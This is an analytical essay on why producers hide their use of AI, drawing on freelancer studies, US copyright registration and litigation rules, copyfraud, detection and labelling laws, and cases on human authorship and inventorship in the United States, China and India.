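Freelancers sell to clients who can ask how they work, so all three motives can apply to them. In *The Dual Impact of AI Use Disclosure*, Hwang and Yang (2025) collected 2024 data on 7,149 creative freelancers and 2,000 others from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Behance, a portfolio site for artists and designers. Creative freelancers who mentioned AI in their profiles or listings earned less per project and per hour than those who did not, and the difference per project remained after the researchers controlled for follower count. Non-creative freelancers who advertised AI skills earned more than those who did not.

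Creative freelancers who mentioned AI may have been paid less for other reasons, since they were also less popular and a computer model rated their work as less visually appealing. The 1.54 per cent of creators who sold some services with AI and others without charged about the same for both. This comparison holds the person constant, but the group may be too small to reveal a modest difference.

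The result for non-creative freelancers fits a dislike of AI in art better than it fits the copyright motive. The human authorship requirement applies to an AI-written report or program just as it does to a picture, so if the lack of copyright were the main drawback of disclosing AI use, disclosure should hurt these freelancers too. The comparison is imperfect, since they may be advertising the ability to work with AI rather than selling its output, and their clients may have little use for copyright.

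Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, interviewed 41 freelancers about disclosing AI use to clients. Sixteen mentioned AI only if a client asked, five always volunteered it and three would not disclose it at all. The others decided case by case or presented AI as a minor aid. Most of those who kept quiet thought of AI as ordinary software and found it awkward to bring up, and did not mention fearing a bad reaction. Some took a tight deadline or a low fee as permission to use it. The few who refused to disclose worried about losing clients' trust or future contracts. The researchers do not report copyright among the reasons.

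Many of these freelancers conceal AI use without intending to deceive. In the accompanying surveys of 100 workers and 145 clients, 26 per cent of clients expected workers to disclose AI use without being asked, but only 9 per cent of workers said they would. Nearly two-thirds of workers believed clients could usually recognise AI work anyway, while clients were much less sure they could.

Some workers deliberately hide their AI use because of client rules. When Hwang and colleagues showed real client policies to another 100 workers, those who read a ban on AI often concluded that they should hide any use, since admitting it would prove they had broken the rule. Workers were more willing to disclose under policies that encouraged AI. This motive is unrelated to ownership, and workers may have less reason to hide their use than they think, because 78 per cent of clients said they would allow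 some AI use while only 66 per cent of workers believed they were allowed it.

Price may be another reason producers present AI output as human work. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025, 21 of whom used AI in their work. The interviews covered the market for freelance work but not disclosure. One participant, who works in search engine optimisation and social media marketing, said clients justified lower offers by saying, "I can do this with AI, too." Another said the informal minimum price for a logo had fallen from five dollars to between one and three, and blamed inexperienced freelancers and template websites as well as AI.

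A freelancer who admits to using AI gives a client seeking a discount a better argument for one. The freelancer therefore has a reason not to mention it, even when the client has no objection to AI and no interest in copyright. But clients made this argument without knowing how the freelancer worked, so hiding AI use cannot fully protect the price. Only three participants described this pressure directly, and the interviews show how it works but do not measure how common it is.

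How a seller describes the AI's role may matter as much as whether they mention it. *How to Disclose?* (2026), a study of crowdfunding, concludes that creators who disclose limited or assistive use can appear both innovative and authentic. Raj, Berg and Seamans, however, found that fiction readers also penalised work that a person had written with AI's help. Crowdfunding backers are paying for a future product, so they may care less about who wrote the description.

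Nondisclosure alone does not show a producer's motive. None of the 14,419 self-published books in one study disclosed AI use, but their writers could have feared readers' reactions, hoped to keep a copyright or not used AI at all.

### How to isolate the copyright motive

A direct test would compare concealment under two ownership rules while everything else stayed the same. No published study appears to have done this.

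The nearest study, *Cat-and-Mouse in the Gallery* (Du, Xue and colleagues, 2026), compares a digital art platform just before and after two changes to its AI labeling. When the platform began to require AI labels, fewer creators evaded them. When it later added automatic labels, based on data stored in the image files, evasion rose again as creators learned to get around the detector. Unlabeled works then attracted more engagement and sales. Neither change involved copyright law, so the study shows creators responding to platform rules and buyers' preferences. The same before-and-after method would work for studying a court ruling.

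Researchers could compare how many AI images were labelled as AI-generated before and after Thaler lost in the district court in 2023. Because public attitudes and AI systems were also changing, they would have to compare two groups of sellers. If copyright matters, labelling should have fallen among sellers who license their pictures and hardly changed among those who sell once to a single client. A weak result would be hard to interpret, because the ruling confirmed the Copyright Office's existing practice and well-informed sellers might have adjusted earlier. Researchers would also need a way to identify unlabelled AI work, and the fine-tuned excerpts show how easily the best of it can escape detection.

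A comparison between countries would avoid the timing problem, but it would work only for sellers whose customers are mostly in their own country. British law gives computer-generated works an owner and American law does not, so British sellers on an international marketplace should be more willing than American ones to label AI work. But a British photographer whose customers are mostly American gains little from the British rule, because copyright generally depends on the law of the place where the copying happens.

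An experiment may be the cleanest way to test whether the lack of ownership affects labelling. Researchers could recruit people who sell AI-assisted pictures, tell a randomly chosen half that nobody owns purely AI-generated images, and compare how many in each group labelled their use of AI. The answers in the AI art competition suggest that many sellers don't know this rule. Buyers wouldn't know about the experiment, so their tastes and the platform's rules would be the same for both groups. Any difference in labelling could then come only from what the sellers had learned about ownership.

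## What makes concealment costly

In the worked example, creators stopped hiding the AI's role once the expected penalty, *E*, reached $220. That penalty has two parts:

*E* = *d* × *L*,

where *d* is the chance that somebody finds out and *L* is the loss that follows. If investigators caught only one concealer in a hundred, *L* would have to be $22,000.

Under US copyright law, *d* is close to zero for most works and much higher for the few whose owners go to court. *L* is often no more than the income the producer gained by lying.

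### What applicants must disclose

Since 16 March 2023, anyone applying to register a work has had a duty to disclose any AI-generated material in it. Under the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023), applicants are to explain briefly what the human author contributed and leave the AI's part out of the claim. According to Mondaq, the duty also covers works registered before the guidance, whose owners are expected to correct the record.

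Many producers never have to make this statement, because copyright arises without registration and owners of American works need to register only if they want to sue. internetcases' *Infringement case against OpenAI failed because there was no copyright registration* describes a plaintiff whose pending application was not enough. Early registration also lets the owner claim lawyers' fees and statutory damages, which are set by law and require no proof of loss. Registration therefore matters to a photo library that threatens to sue people who copy its pictures, but a seller who would never sue can ignore it.

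The U.S. Copyright Office receives about half a million applications a year and does not usually investigate the facts stated in them. It accepts a stated fact unless the fact is implausible or conflicts with the Office's own records or with public knowledge. Its 2023 guidance mentions applicants who disclosed no AI content but named an AI tool in the work's title or acknowledgements, a mistake only careless applicants would make.

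Few applicants disclosed AI use in the first year. In February 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office's *USCO Letter on AI and Copyright Initiative Update* reported that examiners had looked at hundreds of works with AI-generated material since the guidance and registered well over 100. Those works were less than one per cent of all applications, but nobody knows how many applicants failed to disclose AI use when they should have.

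In the best-known correction, the Copyright Office learned from social media that Kris Kashtanova had used AI to make the images in *Zarya of the Dawn*, which the application had not mentioned. The Office asked for an explanation, then cancelled the registration and replaced it with a narrower one that excludes the images. Kashtanova had applied before the guidance on disclosing AI use existed, so the omission may have been innocent. But Kashtanova ended up with the same registration that full disclosure would have secured, so a deliberate concealer would have been no worse off.

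### When a false application defeats a lawsuit

A company sued for copying has a stronger reason than the Copyright Office does to find out how a work was made. If it shows that the registration was false, it may defeat the lawsuit without arguing about the copying.

Section 411(b) of the Copyright Act limits this defence. A registration with wrong information still supports a lawsuit unless the applicant knew the information was wrong and the Office would have refused the application had it known. Congress wanted to help people register their works without lawyers and to stop infringers from exploiting those applicants' mistakes, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Unicolors, Inc. v. H&M Hennes & Mauritz, L.P*.

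In February 2022, the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted the first condition generously in *Unicolors, Inc. v. H&M Hennes & Mauritz, L.P.* Unicolors, which owned copyrights in fabric designs, had sued the clothing retailer H&M and won before a jury. H&M argued that the registration was invalid because Unicolors had put 31 designs into one application without meeting the requirements for doing so. The majority held that section 411(b) excuses mistakes of law as well as mistakes of fact, so an applicant who knows all the facts but misunderstands the rule has not knowingly given wrong information.

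The same reasoning would protect a hobbyist who registers a generated picture without having heard of the human authorship requirement, but it would help a film studio much less. Weintraub Tobin's *Is That Bird a Cardinal or a Scarlet Tanager* (2022) explains that judges need not believe every claim of ignorance. They can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge, and can consider how complicated the rule is and how much experience the applicant has with copyright. The hobbyist's protection is also limited, because section 411(b) saves the registration but does not create a copyright, so the defendant can still argue that no human made the picture.

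For the second condition, the judge must ask the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, whether the Office would have refused registration if it had known the truth. A Massachusetts court did this in January 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Response of the Register of Copyrights* (2026). The claimant had allegedly failed to disclose that a third party supplied the text, photographs and layout of a builder's brochure. A court could ask the same question about AI-generated images.

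Litigation makes concealed AI use more likely to be discovered because each side can demand the other's files and question its staff under oath. Noti-Victor (2026) argues in *Copyright Litigation After Generative AI* that courts will have to investigate how works were made. A judge can recognise a fact or a borrowed plot by reading a novel, but often cannot tell which sentences came from a machine. The parties will therefore have to examine prompts, drafts and editing decisions, which will make lawsuits slower and more expensive.

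Few copyright disputes are decided at trial. *Copyfraud* (Mazzone, 2006) reports that of the 1,889 civil copyright cases that federal district courts closed in 2002, only 1.5 per cent ended in a judgment after a trial, while more than 40 per cent settled. A registration also counts as initial evidence of ownership, so the accused copier must pay to disprove it. For a small business that receives a $500 demand over a picture on its website, paying is usually cheaper than finding out whether a person made the picture.

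### Copyfraud

Mazzone uses the term "copyfraud" for claiming copyright in public domain material. He found copyright notices on modern reprints of Shakespeare's plays, on Beethoven's piano scores and on a pocket edition of the US Constitution. People who believe such a notice pay for permission they do not need or decide not to use the work.

Mazzone blames false copyright claims on unequal penalties. Wilfully copying one protected work can cost the copier up to $150,000 in statutory damages. Falsely claiming copyright in a work that nobody owns is a crime with a maximum fine of $2,500, and prosecutors must prove that the claimant knew the claim was false. The Copyright Act gives people who paid a false claimant no right to sue. Between 1999 and 2002, he counted eight prosecutions for fraudulent copyright notices and only two completed prosecutions for false statements in registration applications.

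Those figures are more than twenty years old, but the maximum fine for a false application was still $2,500 when Mondaq described it. In the worked example, that fine would deter concealment if about one concealer in eleven had to pay it. At a prosecution rate close to the one Mazzone found, the fine adds practically nothing to *E*.

Unowned AI output is easier to claim falsely than Shakespeare. Anyone who knows the date of *Macbeth* can tell that a copyright notice on the play's text is invalid, but a generated picture may show no sign that it is free to use. False claims on AI output should therefore be less likely to be discovered than those on the reprints Mazzone studied, which were already widespread.

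Mazzone mainly proposed letting private parties punish copyfraud. Congress would allow injured users to sue and would pay a share of the penalty to anyone who tracked down a false claim. The penalty would grow with the number of copies sold under the false notice. This would raise *L* for large sellers and give strangers a reason to investigate, which raises *d*. The proposal would work less well for AI output unless investigators could get the producer's files.

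### Copyright misuse

Under the doctrine of copyright misuse, a court can refuse to enforce a valid copyright if its owner has used it to control something the copyright does not cover. In *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, Noti-Victor proposes applying this defence against producers who claim that a person created an entire work when an AI made part of it. The producer would then be unable to enforce the copyright even in the part a person made.

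Two older cases that Mazzone cites show how the misuse defence works. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a software company's copyright because its standard licence barred customers from developing rival products. The defendant could use the defence even though it had never signed that licence. In 1991 a federal court in Illinois refused to enforce a software copyright because the owner had claimed parts of the program that copyright did not protect. A producer who claims copyright in AI-generated images does something similar.

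Misuse raises the loss from being found out above the gain from concealment. Suppose a comic book earns $100,000 in licence fees, of which $40,000 depends on text a person wrote and $60,000 on images an AI made. An honest publisher keeps the $40,000. If a publisher who is found out loses only the claim to the images, concealment pays unless discovery is certain. If the publisher loses everything, concealment pays only while the chance of discovery is below 60 per cent.

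A 10 per cent chance of discovery would be enough to deter a publisher from concealing the AI's role in a comic whose human part earns 90 per cent of the fees. The threat of losing copyright has no effect on the publisher of a comic made entirely by a machine, because that publisher has no valid copyright to lose. The misuse doctrine therefore deters people who add a little AI to their own work far more than it deters people who let the AI do everything.

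*Regulating Hidden AI Authorship* calls a work in this position "essentially valueless", which is too strong, because the publisher can still sell copies. The loss may also be temporary. The Supreme Court patent decision that inspired the copyright defence allowed the owner to enforce the right again after abandoning the bad practice and letting its effects wear off.

Mazzone explains that only someone whom the copyright owner has already taken to court can raise copyright misuse, although The Regulatory Review writes of private plaintiffs suing producers for it. The doctrine therefore does not help readers who bought the comic because they thought a person had drawn it. Courts also require a connection between the misuse and the copyright in dispute. Mazzone's example is a publisher who sues over its own introduction to *The Federalist*, a collection of eighteenth-century essays. The defendant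 can point to a false notice on that book but probably not to one on the publisher's *Macbeth*. By the same logic, a studio that hid AI images in one film could still enforce its copyright in the next. When Mazzone wrote, some federal courts had rejected the defence or declined to decide whether it existed.

In his 2026 article, Noti-Victor suggests that plaintiffs who cannot produce records of how their work was made should have to show a closer resemblance between their work and the defendant's in order to win. The Copyright Office could store such records. This rule would penalize potential plaintiffs for concealment even if no one caught them lying, but it would also hurt an honest novelist who threw away the drafts.

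### Detecting AI work

Outside the courts, people discover concealed AI use through software, records attached to files, or someone revealing it. Wu and colleagues cite studies from 2023 in which leading text detectors were often less than 80 per cent accurate and did worse on some languages and on paraphrased text. Detection has since improved on ordinary AI prose, but a determined seller can still evade it, as the excerpts from the fine-tuned ChatGPT showed.

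A detector can also flag human work by mistake, which limits how severely anybody can punish the people it flags. Suppose a marketplace receives 1,000 stories, 100 of them written by AI, and its detector wrongly flags 2 per cent of human work. If it recognises 97 per cent of the AI stories, it flags 97 of them and 18 human ones, so about one accusation in six is wrong. If the AI sellers switch to specially trained models and the detector recognises only 3 per cent, it flags 3 AI stories and the same 18 human ones. Six accusations in seven are then wrong, and a marketplace that banned every flagged seller would mostly be banning people who had written their own stories. The 97 and 3 per cent are the detector's rates for those excerpts before and after fine-tuning. The 2 per cent is an assumption, but with any false alarm rate above zero, the share of wrong accusations rises as the detector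 recognises fewer AI stories.

Provenance marking is meant to record a work's origin when it is made. Under C2PA, an industry standard also known as Content Credentials, software attaches a cryptographically protected record to a file, which can list edits and any use of AI. This helps honest producers prove what they did, but dishonest ones can remove the record by taking a screenshot, and a missing record proves nothing while most files have none. McGurk and Khachaturov add that a file's history does not show whether a person's judgement was essential to the work.

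"Human-made" certificates put the burden of proof on the people who want the higher price. McGurk and Khachaturov expect buyers to rely at first on makers they know personally and later, as imitation improves, on certification bodies. A credible certifier has to check how the work was made, but constantly monitoring a writer's screen would be surveillance. McGurk and Khachaturov suggest targeted statements about who exercised final judgement and who is accountable, which workers could take between platforms. These statements protect workers' privacy, but they are easier to fake than a recording, so a false one is less likely to be caught.

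No method can audit AI use line by line. A novelist who asks a chatbot for a paragraph, reads it and types a slightly altered version leaves no mark in the manuscript. Critics of the human authorship requirement argue that it is pointless to give different rights to works that nobody can tell apart. This argument is strong for small, scattered uses of AI but weaker for wholesale use, because high volume arouses suspicion and employees or chat logs may reveal it. Imperfect detection can still deter concealment if those who are caught lose enough, but American law does not yet impose a large enough loss.

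### Labelling laws

Labelling laws require disclosure whether or not anybody claims a copyright. The law in force longest is China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025. It requires visible or audible labels as well as hidden labels in a file's metadata. People who post AI content must declare it. Platforms must check for the hidden label and, if they find other signs of AI generation, mark the post as suspected AI content even if the user has not declared it. The Measures also forbid maliciously removing or forging the labels.

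The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output in a form that machines can detect. It set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for its transparency duties. People who use those systems have narrower duties. They must disclose deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose the text if a person reviews it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A publisher of AI-written romance novels would therefore have no duty under these provisions to tell readers that AI wrote them.

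California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, after the legislature postponed it from January. Providers of systems with more than a million monthly users must hide an identifying mark in the images, video and audio those systems generate, and offer the public a free tool for detecting it. The Act does not cover text and places no general duty on the artist or company that sells the result.

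The European and Californian laws thus raise *d* more than *L*, and only for output from systems that comply. A seller who runs an openly available model on a home computer may be able to switch off the marking. China's law does more to discourage concealment because it also applies to the person who posts the work and the platform that shows it.

In the United States, members of Congress proposed a labelling law in 2023, but it gained little support. Noti-Victor suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, could instead pursue sellers whose silence about AI misleads buyers in a way that matters to them. The FTC would not need a new statute, and the penalty would apply even to sellers who never register or enforce a copyright. According to The Regulatory Review, however, the FTC's AI cases have focused on competition and personal data, and it has not pursued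 hidden AI authorship.

### When a platform gains from requiring labels

Much of the enforcement falls to platforms. Wu and colleagues report that Meta and YouTube introduced labelling requirements in 2024, while X, Reddit and Bluesky did not adopt mandatory disclosure. They also model when a platform gains from such a rule.

The platform moves first. It either relies on its detector alone to label AI content, or also requires creators to label their own and sets a penalty, *p*, for those it catches hiding AI use. Creators then choose between working by hand, using AI openly and concealing it, and viewers respond last. As before, each audience credits labelled AI work with only a fraction, *f*, of its quality. If the platform exposes a creator who hid the AI, viewers value the work at only a fraction, *k*, of that reduced amount.

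The detection parameter is the probability that the detector classifies a work correctly. It lies between one half, which is no better than tossing a coin, and one. Written here as *a*, it enters the payoff of a creator who hides the AI:

(1 − *r*)[*a*(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − *a*)*v*] − δ*c*.

Here *v* is the quality of AI work compared with 1 for handmade work, *r* is the platform's commission, *c* is the cost of working by hand and δ is the fraction of that cost that remains when using AI. The creator is exposed with probability *a* and then earns the reduced value less the penalty. Otherwise the work earns its full value. An honest AI user earns (1 − *r*)*fv* − δ*c*.

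In the earlier example from this model, AI matches human quality at half the cost (with *k* = 0.8, *r* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.5). If the detector is right 60 per cent of the time, a penalty equal to 11 per cent of a handmade work's revenue is enough to end concealment. If it is right more than about 74 per cent of the time, no penalty is needed, because the loss of trust is enough to deter concealment. These thresholds are low partly because creators can also escape the label by going back to working by hand.

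The main result is that a labelling requirement benefits the platform only when AI quality and the savings from AI are both moderate. In the example, the platform gains when AI quality is between about 0.64 and 1.36 times human quality. Below that range, nobody uses AI, so the requirement changes nothing. Above that range, AI work is so valuable that the platform does not want to discourage creators from using AI or remind viewers where the work came from.

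At equal quality, the labelling requirement cuts the share of creators using AI from 60 to 36 per cent and ends concealment. Without it, 24 per cent of all works would be AI content that the detector missed. The platform's revenue rises by about 5 per cent because creators whose audiences dislike AI return to working by hand. Those creators bear all of the extra cost. Creators' total profit falls by about 11 per cent, and Wu and colleagues prove that a labelling requirement always reduces it.

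A more accurate detector does not help the platform. It changes nothing while AI content is poor and the penalty already prevents concealment, and it reduces profit once AI content is good, because each correct detection lowers the value of something viewers were enjoying. Accuracy is fixed in the model, but a real platform that foresaw this would have little reason to pay for a better detector.

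The model also assumes that creators wrongly flagged by the detector can clear their names at no cost. In the marketplace example, where most accusations were wrong, that assumption would leave out the main harm from enforcement. If appeals took time or sometimes failed, a higher penalty would also frighten people who work by hand, and the platform would have another reason to keep the penalty low.

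## Adding a human in order to own the result

A producer who openly adds a person to an automatic process avoids the risks of concealment and may still get a copyright. In the worked example, a creator with a skill of 0.7 would pay up to $210 for a human step that was certain to secure one. The kind of step producers buy depends on what human contribution officials and courts require for copyright, and on how much of the work they protect once that requirement is met.

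### What a threshold pays for

Suppose an editor costs $30 an hour, the editing does not improve the picture, and courts recognise a copyright in the whole picture once a person has worked on it for a set number of hours. If courts require one hour, the creator buys one, because a second would cost another $30 and add nothing. If they require five hours, the creator buys five. If they require eight, the editing would cost $240, more than the copyright is worth, so the creator buys none.

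A stricter rule therefore brings in more human work only up to a point, here seven hours, and none beyond it. Creators who would have spent more than the required time anyway do not change their hours, while those slightly short of it make up the difference. Across many creators, hours should cluster at the requirement, with few just below it. Economists call this bunching and have found it in tax records, where people report incomes just below the point at which a higher rate starts.

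Real copyright rules do not set a number of hours, so the creator has to guess. If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and five hours, each hour raises the chance of success by a fifth. That is worth $42, so the creator buys all five hours. If the threshold could fall anywhere up to ten hours, each hour is worth only $21 and the creator buys none. A vague rule can thus lead producers to buy more human work than it requires, or none at all.

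The United States weakens the incentive to add a token human step by protecting only what the person contributed. Suppose an hour of retouching accounts for 5 per cent of a picture's value. A copyright in the retouching alone would be worth about $10.50, well below the editor's fee. The hour would pay for itself only if the retouching accounted for more than a seventh of the value.

This check is weaker than it looks, because a customer who wants the picture usually wants all of it. If the producer publishes only the retouched version, nobody else has the raw output, and a copier would have to find and remove the editor's changes. The public record may not identify those changes, because applicants can exclude unprotected material in a few words, such as "some preexisting material", as the government explains in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary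 Judgment* (2026). Copying a picture with a tiny protected part may not infringe anything, but the customer would have to pay a lawyer to find out.

### What American officials have accepted

The Copyright Office recognized a limited copyright in *Zarya of the Dawn* for Kris Kashtanova's text and arrangement of the pictures. *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works* (Ladhani, 2026) compares that decision with five others by the Office. In two of them, an artist had given the AI system one of their own pictures to work from.

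The US Copyright Office registered Kashtanova's "Rose Enigma" because the original drawing was still visible. Ankit Sahni entered his own photograph of a sunset into an AI painting app called RAGHAV, with Vincent van Gogh's "The Starry Night" as a style guide, and called the result "SURYAST". The Office refused to register it because it found that the app had decided where many of the expressive elements went, and that nobody could separate Sahni's contribution from the rest.

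Both artists did creative work before using the AI, but only Kashtanova's was still visible in the finished picture. An artist who knows this has a reason to let the AI change the original less, or to add something recognisable afterwards, even if a bolder transformation would make a better picture.

*Copyrighting AI and Art* (IP & Media Law Updates, 2026) reports that Sahni's company sued on 8 May 2026 and considers the case stronger than one about prompts alone. The Copyright Office usually asks applicants to exclude the AI's part, but it is unclear what Sahni could exclude, since he took the photograph and chose the style.

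In January 2025 the Office registered "A Single Piece of American Cheese", a picture assembled entirely from AI-generated material. The artist, Kent Keirsey, recounts registering his work in Copyright Alliance's *Creator Spotlight with Creative Technologist Kent Keirsey* (2026). He generated an image with Stable Diffusion, then erased, adjusted and edited parts of it by hand. The Office first refused his application, but accepted it after he argued that he had selected, coordinated and arranged the material. Ladhani describes this as the first registration of an image made wholly from AI output.

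Ladhani adds that Keirsey's claim would probably have failed if he had told the AI to make the changes for him. Two identical pictures could therefore differ in legal status because one artist moved the pieces with a mouse and the other typed instructions. The distinction follows from the Office's view that a prompt leaves the expression of an idea to the machine. But it also gives a studio a reason to pay for manual work that software could do equally well, even when the same person would make the same choices either way.

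### Allen v. Perlmutter

Jason Allen used Midjourney to make "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", which won an art contest at the Colorado State Fair. When he applied to register it in September 2022, he named himself as the only author and did not mention AI, but press coverage alerted the Copyright Office. Allen told the examiner that he had entered prompts at least 624 times, but he would not show the Office the prompts. Midjourney returned four images for each prompt. He picked one, asked for variations and accepted one of those, then fixed flaws in Photoshop and enlarged the picture with other software.

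The examiner agreed that Allen's edits added new creative authorship and offered to consider registering the work if he limited his claim to them. He declined, the Office refused the application, and Allen sued in federal court in Colorado in September 2024.

The government's brief compares Allen to a client who tells a contractor what to make. It cites a case in which a woman who described her company's needs to programmers was not an author of the program they wrote. In another case, a man who gave a printer detailed directions for combining a set of maps could be the author, because the printer only carried them out mechanically. On this reasoning, Allen's 624 prompts give him no better claim to authorship than a single prompt would. According to IP & Media Law Updates, Allen replies that photographers receive copyright even when chance affects the picture, so the Copyright Office is holding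 AI users to a standard it has never applied to anyone else.

Both sides had finished their written arguments by May 2026, and the court apparently had not ruled by early December. A ruling would probably be the first by an American court on how much human direction is enough. Even if Allen wins, the judge might only tell the Office to examine the facts of each application more closely.

Allen's refusal to disclaim the AI-generated material is what one would expect if a token human contribution earns protection too narrow to be worth much. A disclaimer would probably have got him a certificate, but it would have covered his Photoshop edits and left out most of the picture that won the prize. He may also have wanted a test case, though, and one artist willing to sue the government is a poor guide to how others behave.

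### Prompts and records in China

Chinese courts have been more willing to treat prompting as creative work. In *Li v Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court found that the plaintiff was the author of an image made in Stable Diffusion, which the defendant had used to illustrate a poem. *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the plaintiff had made artistic choices while refining the image through several rounds of prompts and changes to the settings. A court in Changshu later reached a similar result.

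The Decoder's *Beijing Internet Court grants copyright to AI-generated image* reports that the plaintiff won 500 yuan, or about $70. According to CMS's *Li v Liu*, the court also ordered the defendant to post an apology for at least 24 hours and said that the plaintiff should clearly state which AI technology or model produced the image. An American applicant who discloses AI use gets a narrower copyright, but under the Beijing ruling the author can disclose it and keep the copyright in the image, and so has little copyright reason to hide it.

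On 19 March 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang became the first in China to deny copyright in AI-generated pictures, according to China Law Insight. The plaintiff, Feng, had sued over three images of butterfly-shaped chairs. PYMNTS reports that the court stressed that the system's output was random and that Feng could not reproduce the pictures even with the same prompts. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (2025), the test the judges applied requires the user to document how the work was made, show that the AI was only a tool, and point to distinctive choices, such as refining the prompts or adjusting the settings to alter the first output.

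The Beijing Internet Court took a similar line when it ruled against a plaintiff who could not provide records of the creative process, according to MLex's *AI copyright dispute in China tests burden of proof for creators* (2025). China Trademark Agency's *Claiming Copyright for AI-Generated Images*, a commercial agency's account, reports that the plaintiff, Zhou, had no prompts or generation history and could not explain the steps, and that an appeal court upheld the decision. Linklaters' *Documentation of creative processes is crucial to claim copyright* advises creators to keep evidence from the start, because courts will probably reject later reconstructions. The Beijing court also recommended better ways to trace how AI output is produced.

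In China, the easiest step likely to qualify a picture for copyright is another round of prompts with the history saved, while in the United States it is a visible edit or arrangement by hand. A studio that wants to own the same picture in both countries has to do both.

A saved history is only partial evidence of human choice. An AI agent can write 150 prompts, vary the settings each time and store the log without anyone looking at the images. An artist who made careful choices but kept no records could lose, as Zhou may have.

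### The Indian refusal

In August 2026 the Indian Copyright Office considered "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", a picture that Stephen Thaler had failed to register in the United States. Thyagarajan (2026), in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*, reports that his Indian application named his system DABUS as the author and Thaler himself as the owner.

Indian law says that the author of a computer-generated artistic work is "the person who causes the work to be created". The Registrar of Copyrights, Unnat Pandit, held that this person was Thaler. Thaler argued that DABUS had produced the picture without a prompt or any human intervention at the time. Pandit answered that DABUS had not designed itself, chosen its training method or supplied its training material, which included photographs Thaler had taken. He also rejected a comparison with companies and Hindu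 idols, which Indian law can treat as legal persons. He accepted that an AI-generated work could be original enough for copyright, but the Office rejected the application because Thaler would not change who was named as the author.

Thaler and Allen both turned down a registration that depended on what they wrote on a form. Allen would have received rights in his own edits, whereas Thaler could apparently have had the copyright in a picture that he said no human had made. An Indian producer therefore has little need to add a token edit, because whoever set up the system can truthfully be named as the author. That person's role could still be nominal, since they need not have made any decision about the particular picture.

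### Naming an inventor

Patent law has no equivalent of thin copyright, so having a human inventor can be worth the whole value of the invention. The incentive to find one is therefore much stronger than in copyright.

In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) issued guidance on how much a person must do for an AI-assisted invention to be patented. At least one human had to contribute significantly to each claim (a numbered statement of what the patent covers). The USPTO adapted a test courts use to decide whether a colleague counts as a joint inventor. The contribution had to be significant to the idea or to making it work, could not be trivial compared with the whole invention, and had to go beyond explaining what experts already knew.

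Posing a problem to an AI system, or owning the system, did not make someone an inventor, but designing a prompt to draw out a particular solution could. In one of the USPTO's examples, two people asked an AI system to design a transaxle, part of the drive mechanism, for a remote-controlled car. Building the system's design did not make them inventors, but modifying the casing based on their own experiments did. Such examples help honest applicants, and they also show those reluctant to contribute how small a qualifying change can be.

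The USPTO withdrew this guidance in November 2025. It reasoned that the test for joint inventors compares people with one another, so it does not apply when one person works with a machine. The office now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a research database, and applies the ordinary test of whether a person formed a definite and complete idea of the invention.

This standard is demanding on paper, since a significant contribution is less than a complete idea, but it may be easier to meet in practice. Examiners presume that the inventors named on an application are the real ones, and they no longer have a separate test for AI-assisted inventions. A chemist who reads and understands an AI system's proposal for a new molecule has a complete idea of the molecule in mind. No appeals court appears to have settled whether that counts as conceiving the molecule or only as reading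 the answer.

Suppose an AI system designs a manufacturing process that would be worth $10 million with a patent and $4 million as a trade secret. If no person conceived the process, the honest choice is to keep it secret. A company that instead names an engineer who only approved the design gets the $10 million, unless a rival later proves what happened. The company would then lose the patent and would normally have lost the secret too, because patent applications are normally published. Ignoring other penalties, naming the engineer is more profitable on average than secrecy if the chance of losing the patent is below 60 per cent. For a drug that rivals can analyse once it is on sale, the secret is worth almost nothing, so naming a person is more profitable at nearly any chance of losing the patent.

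Lying about who invented something carries other penalties. Inventors must sign a declaration, and a wilfully false one is punishable by up to five years in prison. A court can refuse to enforce a patent if the applicant deliberately deceived the USPTO. Companies accused of infringing valuable patents also have good reason to question the named inventors under oath and read their laboratory notes, so a false claim is more likely to be discovered than one about a stock photograph. But these penalties are for deliberate deception, and an engineer who tested the AI's design and changed one setting may sincerely believe that this was inventing.

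### When a human reviewer changes the result

A human step is real to the extent that the result would have been different without it. An editor who approves 990 of 1,000 generated pictures unchanged has only nominal involvement in those 990, while one who rejects 900 and reworks the rest has real involvement. Ownership does not follow this distinction exactly. Allen changed the result a great deal by rejecting hundreds of images, but the Copyright Office does not count that toward authorship. Removing a sixth finger from a hand also improves the picture, but it may not be creative enough for copyright.

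Governments face a related problem when they require officials to check automated decisions, such as those about welfare benefits or bail. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the required oversight, and that requiring it makes flawed systems look acceptable. Where a law restricts only decisions made solely by a machine, an agency can avoid the restriction by having an official approve each one. Copyright creates a similar opening, except that the nominal human step brings a new right instead of removing a restriction.

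Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it. A copyright claimant could do something comparable by submitting the raw output with the finished work. Allen's examiner asked for the raw image, and in its brief the government set it beside the finished work to show how much of the Midjourney picture remained.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers often add a person to an automated system without deciding what the person is there to do. The person might be there to correct errors, explain decisions, slow the process down, take responsibility or preserve jobs, and someone who is good at one of these roles may be useless at another. The person's role is clearer in copyright than in most of the systems they discuss, since it is to supply creative expression. But a studio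 that adds an editor for the sake of ownership cares only whether the Copyright Office will accept the contribution, so it has no reason to give the editor the time or authority to change much.

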